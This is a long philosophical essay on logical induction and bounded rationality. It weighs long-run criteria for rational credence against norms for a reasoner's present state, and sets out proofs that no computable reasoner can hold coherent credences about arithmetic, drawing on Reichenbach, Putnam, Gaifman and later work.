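*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies the idea of limited bookmakers to language models by proposing to train them against an opponent that learns to bet against them. In summarizing earlier work, it says that logical induction defines "rational credence" as credence that polynomial-time traders cannot exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues claim less than this. They define a property of infinite sequences of credences, and a further argument is needed to show that this property makes any particular credence in the sequence rational.

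The same summary also covers a different way of using bets to assess imperfect credences, which statisticians introduced in 2002 and Staffel has developed philosophically. It measures a credal state's incoherence by the loss a bookmaker could guarantee, relative to the size of the bets. In the example of the two tickets on tomorrow's weather, the guaranteed loss was $5 on tickets that cost $105. Someone who would pay only $101 for the same two tickets is less incoherent by this measure, and we can tell this from her credences on a single morning. But Nora's credence of 0.1 still makes her incoherent by this measure, unless it too limits what the bookmaker can work out.

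## What a standard for whole sequences says about a single day

The logical induction criterion places no limit on Nora's prices on any one morning. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this in a theorem they call closure under finite perturbations. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. Their example takes a logical inductor and resets every price on day 23 to zero. On that day Nora sets the price of both "1+1=2" and its negation at zero, yet her sequence of prices is still a logical inductor.

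To see why, suppose that Nora's original prices form a logical inductor but that Omar could exploit the altered ones. Say he buys a million shares on day 23, when everything is free. The same orders in the original market would cost at most $1 million more on day 23 and the same on every other day, so his total profits in the two markets never differ by more than $1 million. If his gains are unlimited and his losses are limited in the altered market, the same is true in the original market, and he exploits that too. But nobody can exploit a logical inductor, so Omar can't exploit the altered prices either.

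The full proof has to handle traders whose orders depend on old prices. Omar might, for example, buy extra shares every day after day 23 if a certain sentence was cheap that day. The sentence wasn't cheap in the original market, so his orders there would be different on every later day. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore give a copy of the trader "false reports" about the prices on the altered days, so that the copy places the orders Omar would have placed in the altered market.

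The argument works for any finite number of days and any prices that a program could calculate. The criterion therefore rules out no credal state that Nora could write down on a given day. It allows her to be certain on day 23 that her digit of π is a 7 because she likes the number. It also allows her to charge 12 cents for "X and E" and 1 cent for E, as in the example of a market whose prices on day 17 don't yet reflect how "and" works.

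She can't do this forever. If all her prices fell to zero on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, Omar could get a free share in "1+1=2" each time, and his gains would have no limit. The criterion therefore requires such absurd days to stop eventually, but it doesn't specify when.

Many Bayesians accept Cromwell's rule, which reserves credences of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who begged his opponents to think it possible that they might be mistaken. For a reasoner who is still learning logic, the obvious version would reserve those credences for sentences she has refuted or proved. Logical inductors don't obey this version. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that a logical inductor might occasionally become certain, wrongly, that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four, but they reply that it always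 corrects such errors. A person who conditionalizes can never raise a credence of 0, so her mistake would be permanent, whereas Nora can go back to her old prices on day 24.

### The old objection to long-run defences of induction

Philosophers had long before met this difficulty when debating whether anyone can justify predicting the future from the past. David Hume argued that nobody can prove that such predictions will succeed. Reichenbach, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, accepted this but thought that Hume had asked for too much. In his example, a doctor doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could, so the patient is right to have the operation.

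Reichenbach held that induction aims to find the limit that a frequency approaches in the long run, such as the proportion of heads in an endless series of coin tosses. His method, the "straight rule", takes the proportion observed so far as the estimate. If 60 of the first 100 tosses were heads, the estimate is 60%. The estimates approach the limit if there is one, and if there isn't, no other method could have found one.

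But infinitely many other rules have the same guarantee. Reichenbach himself mentions rules that add a correction to the observed proportion, provided the correction shrinks to zero as observations accumulate. Suppose the correction is 30 divided by the number of tosses. After 100 tosses it adds 0.3, which makes the estimate 90%, but after 10,000 tosses it adds only 0.003. A suitable correction can produce any estimate after 100 tosses.

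Reichenbach preferred the straight rule because he thought it carried the smallest risk. He didn't think the choice mattered much, since all these rules eventually lead to the same value. But the choice matters to someone betting on toss 101, because she would accept very different odds at 60% and at 90%.

Salmon (1991), in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, recalls that most other philosophers found Reichenbach's arguments unpersuasive. Salmon had earlier tried to rescue them in *On Vindicating Induction* by adding conditions that an estimate must meet at every stage. One required the estimates for all possible outcomes to behave like proportions and add up to 1. Another, linguistic invariance, required that an estimate not depend on the vocabulary used to describe the evidence.

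Laplace's rule, for example, adds one imaginary observation of each possible outcome. Suppose 6 of 10 balls drawn from a bag were red. If the possible outcomes are "red" and "not red", the rule gives 7/12, or about 58%, as the estimate for red. If they are "red", "blue" and "green", it gives 7/13, or about 54%. The straight rule gives 60% either way.

Salmon argued that every rival to the straight rule leads to a contradiction of this kind. But Nelson Goodman pointed out that the straight rule has a similar problem. Call an emerald "grue" if somebody examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The straight rule therefore predicts both that emeralds first examined after 2100 will be green and that they will be blue. To avoid this, Salmon had to restrict the words to which the rule applies.

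His conditions limit what a person may expect after 100 tosses, but they don't follow from the long-run guarantee, so each needs its own defence. Any condition added to the logical induction criterion to rule out Nora's prices on day 23 will also need its own defence, for the same reason.

### Prices that are nearly coherent from some day on

A defender of the criterion can answer that Nora's bad days will end. Affine coherence, the theorem about the seven lottery tickets, guarantees that her prices will eventually fit each pattern that an efficient program can list. After some day, for instance, she will never again charge over a cent more for "X and E" than for E. But she can't find out which day that is, which makes the answer less useful.

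Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no general method can tell her. Suppose there were a program that took any sentence A and any margin, and named a day after which the price of A would always be within that margin of $1 if A was a theorem. Nora could then find out whether any sentence was a theorem by running two searches at once:

- One search looks for a proof of A.
- The other looks for a margin, and a day later than the one the program names for it, on which the price of A is further from $1 than the margin allows.

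If A is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it isn't, the second search succeeds, because a logical inductor's price approaches $1 only for theorems, and so the price of A settles below $1. Either way Nora gets the right answer. But logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem, so no program can compute the days.

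The result also covers patterns, since a series of theorems can be one theorem repeated every day. It shows that Nora has no general way to look up which date counts as "sufficiently late", so on any particular morning she may be unable to tell whether the guarantee has begun to apply. It doesn't show that the prices of interesting sentences take long to become reasonable.

One could try to strengthen the criterion by demanding speed. The philosopher Cory Juhl examines this idea for Reichenbach's problem, where a method would have to reach the true frequency as fast as possible, not just eventually. For logical inductors, the most natural version of this demand can't be met, because there is no fastest logical inductor. Every logical inductor underprices some theorem for a while, since otherwise the program above could output day 1 every time. We can set such a theorem's price to $1 on the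 finitely many days before it settles within a cent of that value. By the theorem about finite changes, the result is another logical inductor. It is faster on that theorem and no slower on any other, and we could improve it again in the same way.

A weaker speed requirement would still count against ruining the prices on some days. If the price of "1+1=2" had settled by day 11, resetting it to zero on day 23 would delay its final settlement by nearly two weeks. Resetting a price on day 2, before it had settled, would cause no delay, however absurd the new price was.

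### What a particular program guarantees

A program produces Nora's prices on day 23, and it may have merits that the criterion leaves out. The program that Garrabrant and colleagues describe limits a trader's winnings on every day, because it never lets its pool of traders get $1 ahead. The third trader on the list has a copy in the pool with a weight of 1/128, and the other copies can lose at most $2 between them. That copy can therefore add no more than $3 to the pool, so the trader can never be more than $3 × 128 = $384 ahead.

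Suppose this trader would take 1,000 shares in "1+1=2" on day 23 if they were free, and fewer as the price rose, so that he never spent more than a dollar or so. At a price of zero he could end up $1,000 ahead. The program can't allow that, so it has to set the price above zero. The criterion alone doesn't imply this, because it sets no specific limit on a trader's winnings.

The protection depends on the trader's place on the list. If he came fortieth, he wouldn't have joined the pool by day 23. The construction works with any list that a program can produce and that includes every efficient trader, so the first 23 entries could all be traders who never place an order. The pool would then be inactive on day 23, and the program could set every price to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their program's running time isn't well defined because it also depends heavily on the order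 in which the program lists traders and fractions. They expect that a market that calculates its prices faster will generally take more days to settle them, but they leave the details open.

A sensible list would put simple traders first. This resembles Hedden's suggestion that a preference for simple hypotheses might help single out the right prior probabilities, and it needs the same kind of defence. Even with a good list, the program gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero on any given day. It therefore prices infinitely many theorems at zero, most of them too long for anyone to read.

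### A separate norm for the present state

Another option is to keep the criterion and judge Nora's prices on day 23 by a different norm. Hacking's proposal that credences should respect the entailments a reasoner has established would rule out a price of zero for "1+1=2" once she had seen the proof. Staffel's standard for unfinished reasoning would also rule out her certainty about her favourite digit, because it doesn't fit anything she has considered. Neither norm conflicts with the criterion over any finite period, because the theorem allows Nora's prices to be changed for better or worse on finitely many days without violating the criterion.

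The criterion can't replace such a norm. Its result about unpredictable digits concerns the price Nora approaches over an endless series of them, but someone betting on a single digit today needs to know what to charge now. Hacking's norm doesn't specify that price either, and Staffel's requires only that it be suitably attuned to what the bettor has worked out.

Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* is more permissive about what someone may think on a given day. It combines the lessons of logical induction with the philosophy of Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey rejected what he called dogmatic probabilism, the view that credences can change rationally only by conditionalizing on something learned for certain. Suppose a shopper sees a cloth in dim light and becomes 80% confident that it is red. On Jeffrey's view, she need not have become certain of some other fact that makes 80% the right figure.

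If her credences conditional on the colour stay the same, she can still work out her other credences. Say she is now 80% sure that the cloth is red, and she is 90% sure that it is wool if it is red and 20% sure if it isn't. Her credence that it is wool should then be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. Philosophers call this rule Jeffrey conditioning, but Jeffrey didn't regard even this rule as compulsory. The betting argument for such rules needs a bookmaker who knows in advance how the person will revise her credences, and people often don't know this themselves. For example, someone might say that if she saw a convincing proof of a surprising theorem, she wouldn't know what to think until she had studied it.

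According to the essay, a reasoner can know her own formula for revising credences and still not know its result, because she has to do the calculation first. Nora is in this position every time she works on π. This is the essay's answer to a programmer who could object that any such formula is predictable, so a machine that followed one would always be open to the betting argument.

The essay concludes that "No single update can be condemned as irrational", but that changing one's mind forever without settling down can be. It argues this through Omar, a bookmaker who buys whenever a price is low and sells whenever it is high. The essay claims that his profit is certain, but this is true only if the price keeps swinging. A bookmaker who can't foresee that it will might buy a ticket and be left with it. That is no problem in logical induction, where a trader needs only to limit his losses,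 but a stricter betting argument would have to establish convergence in some other way.

The credences of people who conditionalize don't always converge. Suppose someone is sure that a coin's chance of landing heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. The coin is actually fair. Each head doubles her odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, both credences are back at 0.5, and the next toss raises one of them to 2/3. With a fair coin, the numbers become equal infinitely often, so her credences never converge.

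She could reply that she was certain the coin wasn't fair, so she needn't worry about what would happen if it was. The essay responds that the real world is too complicated for anyone to include among their hypotheses. She could add more hypotheses, or estimate the frequency by Laplace's rule, which works for a coin of any bias. But suppose the coin then lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times and so on, each run five times as long as the last. Her estimate for heads is about 19% after the second run, 83% after the third and 17% after the fourth, and it keeps swinging forever. Reichenbach's guarantee doesn't apply to this coin, because the proportion of heads has no limit.

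The essay presents convergence as a kind of objectivity. It says that a person's credences may seem to jump about arbitrarily but are always moving towards the point where they will settle, and that she is trying to reach that point as quickly as possible. That may be true of a good reasoner, but it doesn't follow from convergence, since Nora's prices on day 23 moved away from where they eventually settle and her sequence still converges.

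Jeffrey could criticise those prices on other grounds. His theory still requires a person's credences to be coherent at every moment, and a price of zero for both a sentence and its negation is incoherent. According to the essay, logical inductors needn't meet this requirement exactly. Jeffrey's theory therefore restricts Nora's credences on each day but hardly restricts how they change from one day to the next, whereas the logical induction criterion restricts neither over any finite period. But the coherence requirement has a familiar drawback, because it rules out a credence of 0.1 in each possible digit as well as her zeros.

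### Agents who learn from their choices

Judging what someone does might be easier than judging her credences, because she finds out what her choices earn. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard for an agent who faces one decision after another forever. In each round she chooses an option, estimates what it will earn her, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Their theory uses these notions:

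- **Overestimation:** the sum of her estimates so far minus the sum of her rewards. She does not overestimate if, in the long run, the average of this quantity per round is at most zero.
- **Hypothesis:** a method that recommends an option in every round and promises a certain reward for it. She rejects the hypothesis in a round if it promises more than she estimates.
- **Test set:** a set of rounds in which she takes the option that the hypothesis recommends. The record of the hypothesis is the sum of the rewards in those rounds minus the sum of its promises.
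- **Coverage:** she covers a hypothesis if she rejects it only finitely many times, or if its record sinks without limit over the rounds in which she rejects it.

A boundedly rational inductive agent is one who doesn't overestimate and who covers every hypothesis in some chosen class, such as all those computable within a certain time limit. Roughly, if a method keeps predicting higher rewards than she expects, she has to keep testing it, and she may go on ignoring it only if it keeps delivering less than it predicts.

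Their main example is a bet on π. On day t, Nora can take a sure payment or a ticket that pays $1 if the 2^t-th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. On day 20 the ticket concerns digit 1,048,576, and the position doubles every day. Oesterheld and colleagues know of no way to guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than roughly n steps, so Nora soon can't compute the digit in time. If the sure payment is 30 cents on odd days and 60 cents on even days, she ought to learn to take the ticket on odd days and the payment on even days.

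The ban on overestimating doesn't by itself determine what she should estimate on a single day. She could take the ticket every day and alternate between estimating its value at $0 and at $1 without violating the ban, because her estimates would be right on average.

Suppose we also include the hypothesis that always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its promises are always accurate, so its record stays at zero. Nora can therefore reject it only finitely many times, and from some day on she has to estimate at least 30 cents on odd days and 60 cents on even days. Because she doesn't overestimate, she must also earn at least 45 cents a day on average. She could still do this by taking the sure payment every day.

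Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 49 cents. If the digits are unpredictable, the ticket pays 50 cents on average in the rounds where she tests the hypothesis, so its record rises by about a cent per test. If she tests it only finitely often, the record stops changing. Either way, the record doesn't fall without limit, so her estimates must eventually be at least 49 cents every day. The same argument applies to promises of 49.9 cents, 49.99 cents and so on.

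| Conditions on Nora | Estimate on odd days | Estimate on even days | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overestimation | no minimum | no minimum | no minimum |
| Also covers the sure-payment hypothesis | at least 30¢ | at least 60¢ | at least 45¢ |
| Also covers the ticket hypotheses | at least 50¢ | at least 60¢ | at least 55¢ |

Since she can't predict the digits, she can average 55 cents only by taking the ticket on nearly all odd days and the payment on nearly all even days. A hypothesis that promised 90 cents for the ticket wouldn't change this. She would have to test it infinitely often, but its record would fall by about 40 cents per test, and she could make the tests rarer and rarer.

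Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such an agent. In every round, the hypotheses bid in an auction. Each can bid up to the reward it promises, but no more than the money it has. The agent adopts the highest bid as her estimate and takes the option its bidder recommends. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again. In one version, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the sum paid out per round shrinks towards zero.

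This program also guarantees that, at every stage, the agent's total overestimation doesn't exceed the allowances paid out so far, which come to about $24 after a million rounds if rewards are in dollars. But in the early rounds the hypotheses have almost no money and their bids are tiny, so the agent can stay within this limit by expecting very little reward, without choosing well.

The agent has to be slightly slower than the hypotheses she covers, much as a logical inductor has to be slower than its traders. But she can handle decisions that defeat a logically omniscient agent. Suppose Nora can take either 50 cents or a box that contains $1 if her own program would choose the 50 cents and nothing if it would choose the box. If she knew which she was going to choose, she would prefer the other. An agent of this kind learns to take the 50 cents nearly every time, because the hypothesis that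 recommends it and predicts a reward of 50 cents is always correct. The theory uses only the rewards she actually receives, so it doesn't have to settle what the box would have paid.

The theory only partly determines how two such agents will play against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some pairs can learn to cooperate almost always in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each agent cares only about the current round. Other pairs can settle into almost any pattern that gives both players more than they could secure on their own.

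### The first bet

Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agent need not treat a remote binary digit as a 50–50 bet "out-of-the-box". She only has to learn to do so. Nora could take the worse option every day for a million days and still meet the standard, because those days make no difference to an average over an infinite future.

The standard is even more lenient than the logical induction criterion in one respect. Nora could take a sure 30 cents instead of the ticket on days 11, 101, 1,001 and so on, while estimating that she would get 50 cents. She would overestimate by 20 cents on infinitely many days, but these days become so rare that her average overestimate still approaches zero.

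Oesterheld and colleagues think that no one can provide a much more demanding theory. A theory of that kind might tell an agent how to make the best use of ten hours on a particular computer, whatever the problem, or what odds to accept from a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture. They write that "such a theory cannot exist", though they don't set out a proof. They contrast their approach with bounded optimality, which requires finding the best program for a given machine. That is hard in general, and the program's designer may face the same paradoxes as the agent. They can describe how to build their own agents only because they ask for good behaviour in the long run.

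A simple argument supports part of their claim. For any single digit of π, the best program is a very short one that prints the right answer without calculating anything. Nobody can identify that program without knowing the digit, so a theory that required Nora to use it would give her no guidance. If a theory required her to make the best possible use of her time on each separate question, she could often meet that requirement only by luck.

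A first bet can still be open to criticism. Someone who has found nothing to favour either binary digit and pays 99 cents for the ticket has made a mistake, even if she never bets again. We can say so without knowing the best way to spend ten hours, because the price is too high given what she knows. Oesterheld and colleagues begin from a similar judgement about a single choice. They consider a choice between a sure 0.6 and the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, and find it clearly rational to take the 0.6 if nobody can predict the digit. But their theory supports this judgement only for an agent who has already faced many similar choices.

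## A computable reasoner that cannot have coherent credences about arithmetic

A logical inductor's prices become coherent only in the limit. If a program produces the prices of an immortal reasoner like Nora, working longer each day won't let her publish coherent prices for every sentence of arithmetic on day 1, however much time and memory the program has.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, state this limit in passing, and Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, give a full proof. The proof uses these terms:

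- **Arithmetical sentence:** a statement about the whole numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, equality and logical words such as "not", "every" and "some".
- **Theory:** a set of such sentences. It is consistent if no contradiction follows from it, and complete if it contains every sentence or that sentence's negation.
- **Extension of Peano arithmetic:** a theory that contains all the axioms of Peano arithmetic.
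- **Computable credence function:** a program that takes any sentence and any margin of error, and outputs a number within that margin of the reasoner's credence.

Suppose that Nora's credences are coherent and computable, and that she is certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic. A second program can then use her credences to build a theory:

1. It lists all arithmetical sentences in order of length and takes them one at a time.
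2. For each sentence, it considers two credences: that everything it has added so far is true and the new sentence is too, and that everything so far is true but the new sentence is false. These sum to her credence in everything so far, which is positive, so at least one of them is positive.
3. It computes both to smaller and smaller margins until it can tell that one is above zero. It then adds the sentence or its negation accordingly.

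The program can't simply ask which credence is zero, because a credence that looks like zero might be extremely small. But its search for a positive one always ends. Three steps might look like this:

| Next sentence | Credence if added | Credence if negation added | Program adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1=3 | 0 | 1 | the negation |
| Peano arithmetic is consistent | 0.7 | 0.3 | the sentence |
| Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, or 1+1=3 | 0 | 0.7 | the negation |

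Logicians can express the second sentence in arithmetic by using numbers as codes for proofs. Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes it, so Nora can coherently have a credence of 0.7 in it. Both options then have positive credence, and the program adds whichever it verifies first.

The resulting theory is complete, because the program reaches every sentence. It contains the axioms, because Nora has credence 0 in their negations. It is also consistent. Any contradiction would follow from finitely many of its sentences, and a coherent reasoner would have credence 0 that those sentences are all true, but the program chose sentences so that this credence stayed positive at every step. So the program can decide whether any given sentence belongs to this complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic.

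Work by Kurt Gödel in 1931 and J. Barkley Rosser in 1936 rules this out. Suppose another program, called Contrary, checks whether the theory contains the sentence "Contrary outputs 1". It outputs 0 if the theory contains that sentence and 1 if the theory contains its negation. Peano arithmetic can prove the output of any program that finishes running, so in either case the theory contains a sentence that Peano arithmetic refutes. The theory is therefore inconsistent, and Nora's credences can't be both coherent and computable.

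Nora has credence 1 in every theorem, but coherence also allows her to have credence 1 in sentences that are not theorems. A program that computes her credences therefore need not be able to identify the theorems. So a shorter proof that relied only on the fact that no program can identify the theorems would fail.

### Approaching coherence in the limit

A program can still approach coherent credences. Logical inductors do so, and Mercier and colleagues describe a simpler method. A program goes through the sentences and keeps each one unless it contradicts the axioms and the sentences already kept. The program can't always compute in advance whether a contradiction will turn up, so it treats each sentence as consistent until it finds one, and then revises its later choices. It changes its verdict on each sentence only finitely often, and its final verdicts form a complete and consistent theory.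 Assigning credence 1 to the sentences of that theory and 0 to all others is coherent.

These credences are extreme, but the program can produce intermediate ones by starting from several sets of assumptions and taking a weighted average of the results. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent credal state about arithmetic is a weighted mixture of complete, consistent theories. When Nora has credence 0.7 that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the theories containing that sentence have 70% of the weight.

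Mercier and colleagues doubt that credences of this kind are useful, because one can never tell whether the program's current figure is close to the final one, or even whether it is too high or too low. They also prove that no program can supply guaranteed minimums that rise towards the final figures. Suppose a program reported that Nora's credence in A was at least 0.6 and her credence in its negation at least 0.3. Coherent credences in a sentence and its negation sum to 1, so her credence in A could be at most 0.7. As the two minimums rose, the gap between the minimum and maximum for her credence in A would close, and the program would be computing that credence, which is impossible.

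Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the proportion of heads will be within one percentage point of 50% about 95% of the time. Mercier and colleagues point out that no similar bound is available for credences that a program only approaches.

That is a good objection to requiring only a coherent limit. A logical inductor has to meet further requirements, but its guarantees also lack a usable bound on when they start to hold.

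### Certainty about universal claims

Some demands on the limit, including Gaifman's condition, are too strong for any computable sequence to meet. Suppose Nora checks more and more even numbers and finds that each is the sum of two primes, as Goldbach's conjecture states. Gaifman's condition requires her credence in the conjecture to approach certainty as the cases she has checked come to include every case.

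This condition has drastic consequences for a coherent reasoner, even though it sounds like ordinary learning from experience. Mercier and colleagues consider a general form of it that covers universal claims of any complexity. Suppose that Nora has coherent credences and is certain of Peano arithmetic.

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the axioms prove each of its instances, so she is certain of any finite number of them. By Gaifman's condition she must also be certain of the conjecture, whether or not it has a proof. The same goes for every true claim of this form. She is also certain of any true claim that some number has a property of this universal kind, because she is certain of the instance that makes it true. If such a claim is false, she has credence 0 in every instance and so, by Gaifman's condition, in the claim itself. Repeating the argument for more complicated claims shows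 that she has credence 1 in every truth of arithmetic and 0 in every falsehood.

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true arithmetical sentences. But a formula can describe any credences that a program computes or approaches in the limit. So no program can even approach credences that meet Gaifman's general condition.

Garrabrant and colleagues report that a computable sequence with a coherent limit cannot meet the condition even when it is limited to claims like Goldbach's, whose instances a program can check one by one. A program called Switch, which outputs "yes" or "no" every day, shows why. Let S be the sentence "From some day on, Switch always outputs yes." Switch starts with "yes". It changes to "no" if Nora's price for S rises above 67 cents, and back to "yes" if the price falls below 33 cents.

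Nora's price approaches a limit, so it can't keep moving between those two levels forever, and Switch must eventually settle on one answer. Suppose it settles on "yes" from day 50. Then "Switch announces yes every day from day 50" is a true universal claim whose instances Nora can check, so Gaifman's condition requires the claim's price to approach $1. The claim entails S, so the price of S approaches $1 too. But once the price of S passes 67 cents, Switch changes to "no". If Switch had settled on "no", the price of S would have approached zero and Switch would have changed to "yes". Nora therefore can't have computable prices with a coherent limit and also meet Gaifman's condition.

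Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a related theorem in 2013 that needs only a weak form of coherence. Its abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosted the workshop where they worked on it. If a computable sequence of credences converges on certainty in true universal claims of the checkable kind, it will also assign arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short truths one level more complicated. The twin prime conjecture has this more complicated form, because it states that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. (The theorem doesn't say that this particular conjecture is one of the victims.)

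Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that a belief state can't have a computable approximation if it is weakly coherent, satisfies Gaifman's condition and avoids extreme credences in unproved sentences. This rules out an ideal that Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed in 2013. Logical inductors avoid this problem by violating Gaifman's condition. For each n, the axioms prove that no proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic has n or fewer characters. An inductor becomes certain of each of these claims, but its credence that Peano arithmetic is consistent stays below 1 forever.

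The inductor's lasting doubt may not be a fault. The axioms of Peano arithmetic don't rule out a "number" larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on), so Nora can't exclude a counterexample of that kind by checking ordinary numbers. Mercier and colleagues prove that Gaifman's condition follows if she considers only possibilities in which only the ordinary numbers exist. Most people think of the whole numbers this way, and for them the doubt is a real fault. But no computable reasoner with a coherent limit can avoid it in every such case. Someone who rejects coherence at a single time because no program can achieve it should, for the same reason, reject the demand that trajectories avoid this doubt.

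### Patterns that a program cannot learn

Results of this kind go back to a dispute about whether there could be a formula for learning from experience. Rudolf Carnap hoped to define the degree to which any body of evidence confirms any hypothesis. Hilary Putnam thought such a definition should cover a language rich enough for all of empirical science and serve as a design for a "learning machine". In 1963 Putnam argued that no computable method of this kind can learn every pattern that a program can produce.

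The argument works by constructing a pattern to defeat a given method. Suppose a program reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each digit before it appears. It predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. To defeat it, we always make the next digit the opposite of its prediction. It first predicts 0, so the first digit is 1. It then predicts 1, so the second is 0. The digits are now tied, so it predicts 0 and the third is 1. The resulting sequence, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, is easy to continue, but the program gets every digit wrong.

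One can add a rule for alternating sequences, but the improved program will still fail on some other sequence, because every program that always makes a prediction has a sequence that defeats it. That sequence is computable because the program is, so a different program could predict it perfectly. A reasoner with unlimited powers would not have this difficulty. There are only countably many computable sequences, so she could list them all, always predict from the first one that fitted the data, and eventually stop making mistakes.

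Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* explains that a program can do much better if it is allowed to give no answer. In a method that Karlis Podnieks described in 1975, a program that has seen n digits runs the first log₂ n programs on a list of all programs until it finds one that reproduces the data so far, then uses that one to predict the next digit. Suppose program number 10 generates the data. After the first 1,024 digits, the method always gives an answer. It makes at most about 20 wrong predictions in the first million digits, because it never reuses a program that has made a wrong prediction. Its error rate therefore approaches zero on every computable sequence. On other data, however, it may search forever for a program that fits, and there is no general way to tell whether to keep waiting. A norm that requires a reasoner to have a credence in every claim at every moment prevents her from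 using such a method as it stands.

Computable Bayesians face a further problem. Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1988), in *Mechanical learners pay a price for Bayesianism*, construct a problem in which a learner has to work out the right hypothesis from data. They prove four things about it:

- Some Bayesian learner that no program can imitate solves it.
- Some program that is not Bayesian solves it.
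- Some program behaves as a Bayesian on it.
- No program does both.

So Bayesian updating on this problem is computable, but only programs that don't update this way can solve it. Martin and Osherson (1995), in *A note on the use of probabilities by mechanical learners*, reach a similar conclusion about a learner who has to decide whether an endless sequence of heads and tails belongs to a given set. A reasoner with unlimited powers can succeed by computing, at each stage, the probability that the sequence belongs to the set, but this is not always a good strategy for a program.

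Belot's example of "self-describing" sequences illustrates how a standard strategy can limit what a program can learn. Such a sequence begins with some number of 0s followed by a 1, and the number of 0s identifies the program that generates the whole sequence. If it begins 0, 0, 0, 1, then program number 3 generates it. A learner can count the 0s, run that program, and make only one mistake, when she fails to predict the first 1. But a learner who follows the standard strategy of working from a list of complete sequences can't learn them all, because no program can produce a list that includes every self-describing sequence. To do so, it would have to determine which programs keep producing digits forever. The learner who counts the 0s can run program number 3 without first establishing that it will keep producing digits.

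Belot's results are more favorable to Bayesians when the task is to predict the next digit than when it is to identify the right hypothesis. If some program can learn to predict every sequence in a class, so can a program that updates as a Bayesian. But to do this, the Bayesian program may have to ignore relevant things it knows from the start and never become highly confident in its predictions, even after it has stopped making mistakes. A person who had been right a million times and was still only slightly more confident than not in her next prediction would be a successful predictor, but her credences would be hard to defend as a response to her evidence.

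Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte argued in the 1990s that the limits of computation and Hume's problem of induction have the same source. Someone watching a program to see whether it will ever stop is in much the same position as someone watching swans to see whether one will be black, because however long they have waited without seeing it happen, it could still happen the next moment.

Kelly's approach judges a method by whether it settles on the truth and how often it changes its mind on the way. In *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, Namachivayam (2026) presents this as an alternative to Bayesianism whose main norm is Ockham's razor, understood as avoiding unnecessary changes of mind. Suppose Alice has promised to keep an agreed sum in an account that Bob watches. No method is sure to settle on the right answer about whether the balance will eventually stay above that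 sum for good. But Bob can settle whether it will fall below the sum at most twice and then stay above it, if he is willing to change his mind up to five times.

If Nora applied the norm to mathematics, she would assume that a sentence is not a theorem until she found a proof, so she would change her mind about it at most once. Unlike the logical induction criterion, this norm can be violated on a single day. If she announced on day 23 that an unproved sentence was a theorem, she would violate it, because she might have to retract the announcement and later reinstate it. A program can also follow this norm. But the norm makes no use of evidence short of proof, and Nora needed credences to take account of that evidence.

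### When computable Bayesians do reach the truth

A computable reasoner can still have coherent credences about some subjects, such as coin tosses. Someone who thinks a coin is fair can have credence 1/8 that the next three tosses will all be heads, and a program can compute coherent credences for every claim about a finite number of tosses. *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando 2025) uses credences of this type to model reasoners who can compute only what a program can.

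A theorem by Paul Lévy implies that a Bayesian's estimates will, with probability 1, converge to the truth as her evidence increases. Sceptics reply that this probability is her own, so the theorem shows only that she is certain she will succeed. Huttegger and colleagues respond by identifying the sequences of observations on which success is guaranteed. For a reasoner with computable credences, these are the algorithmically random sequences. Roughly, a sequence is algorithmically random if it passes every test a program could use to detect that it is atypical, given her credences. For example, if she thinks a coin is fair, an endless run of heads would fail such a test.

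The person who was sure that a coin's chance of heads was either 1/3 or 2/3, when it was really 1/2, had credences that swung back and forth forever. This result explains why she failed. She expected the proportion of heads to approach one third or two thirds, so a sequence with half heads is not random by her standards. But the result doesn't help her avoid failure, because she can't tell beforehand whether the actual sequence will be typical by those standards.

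Zaffora Blando shows that two computable Bayesians with different starting credences will come to agree if they agree about which sequences are random. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando 2024), the earlier paper behind the convergence result, also identifies when a program can compute how quickly convergence will happen. This kind of information is missing when a program can only approach credences about arithmetic.

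### In defence of an unattainable ideal

A defender of coherence can accept all these theorems and deny that they count against it. Truth is even harder to achieve than coherence. No program can list all and only the truths of arithmetic, but nobody concludes that a false belief about arithmetic is not a mistake. Coherence could likewise be a standard for assessing credences even if a computable reasoner cannot achieve it.

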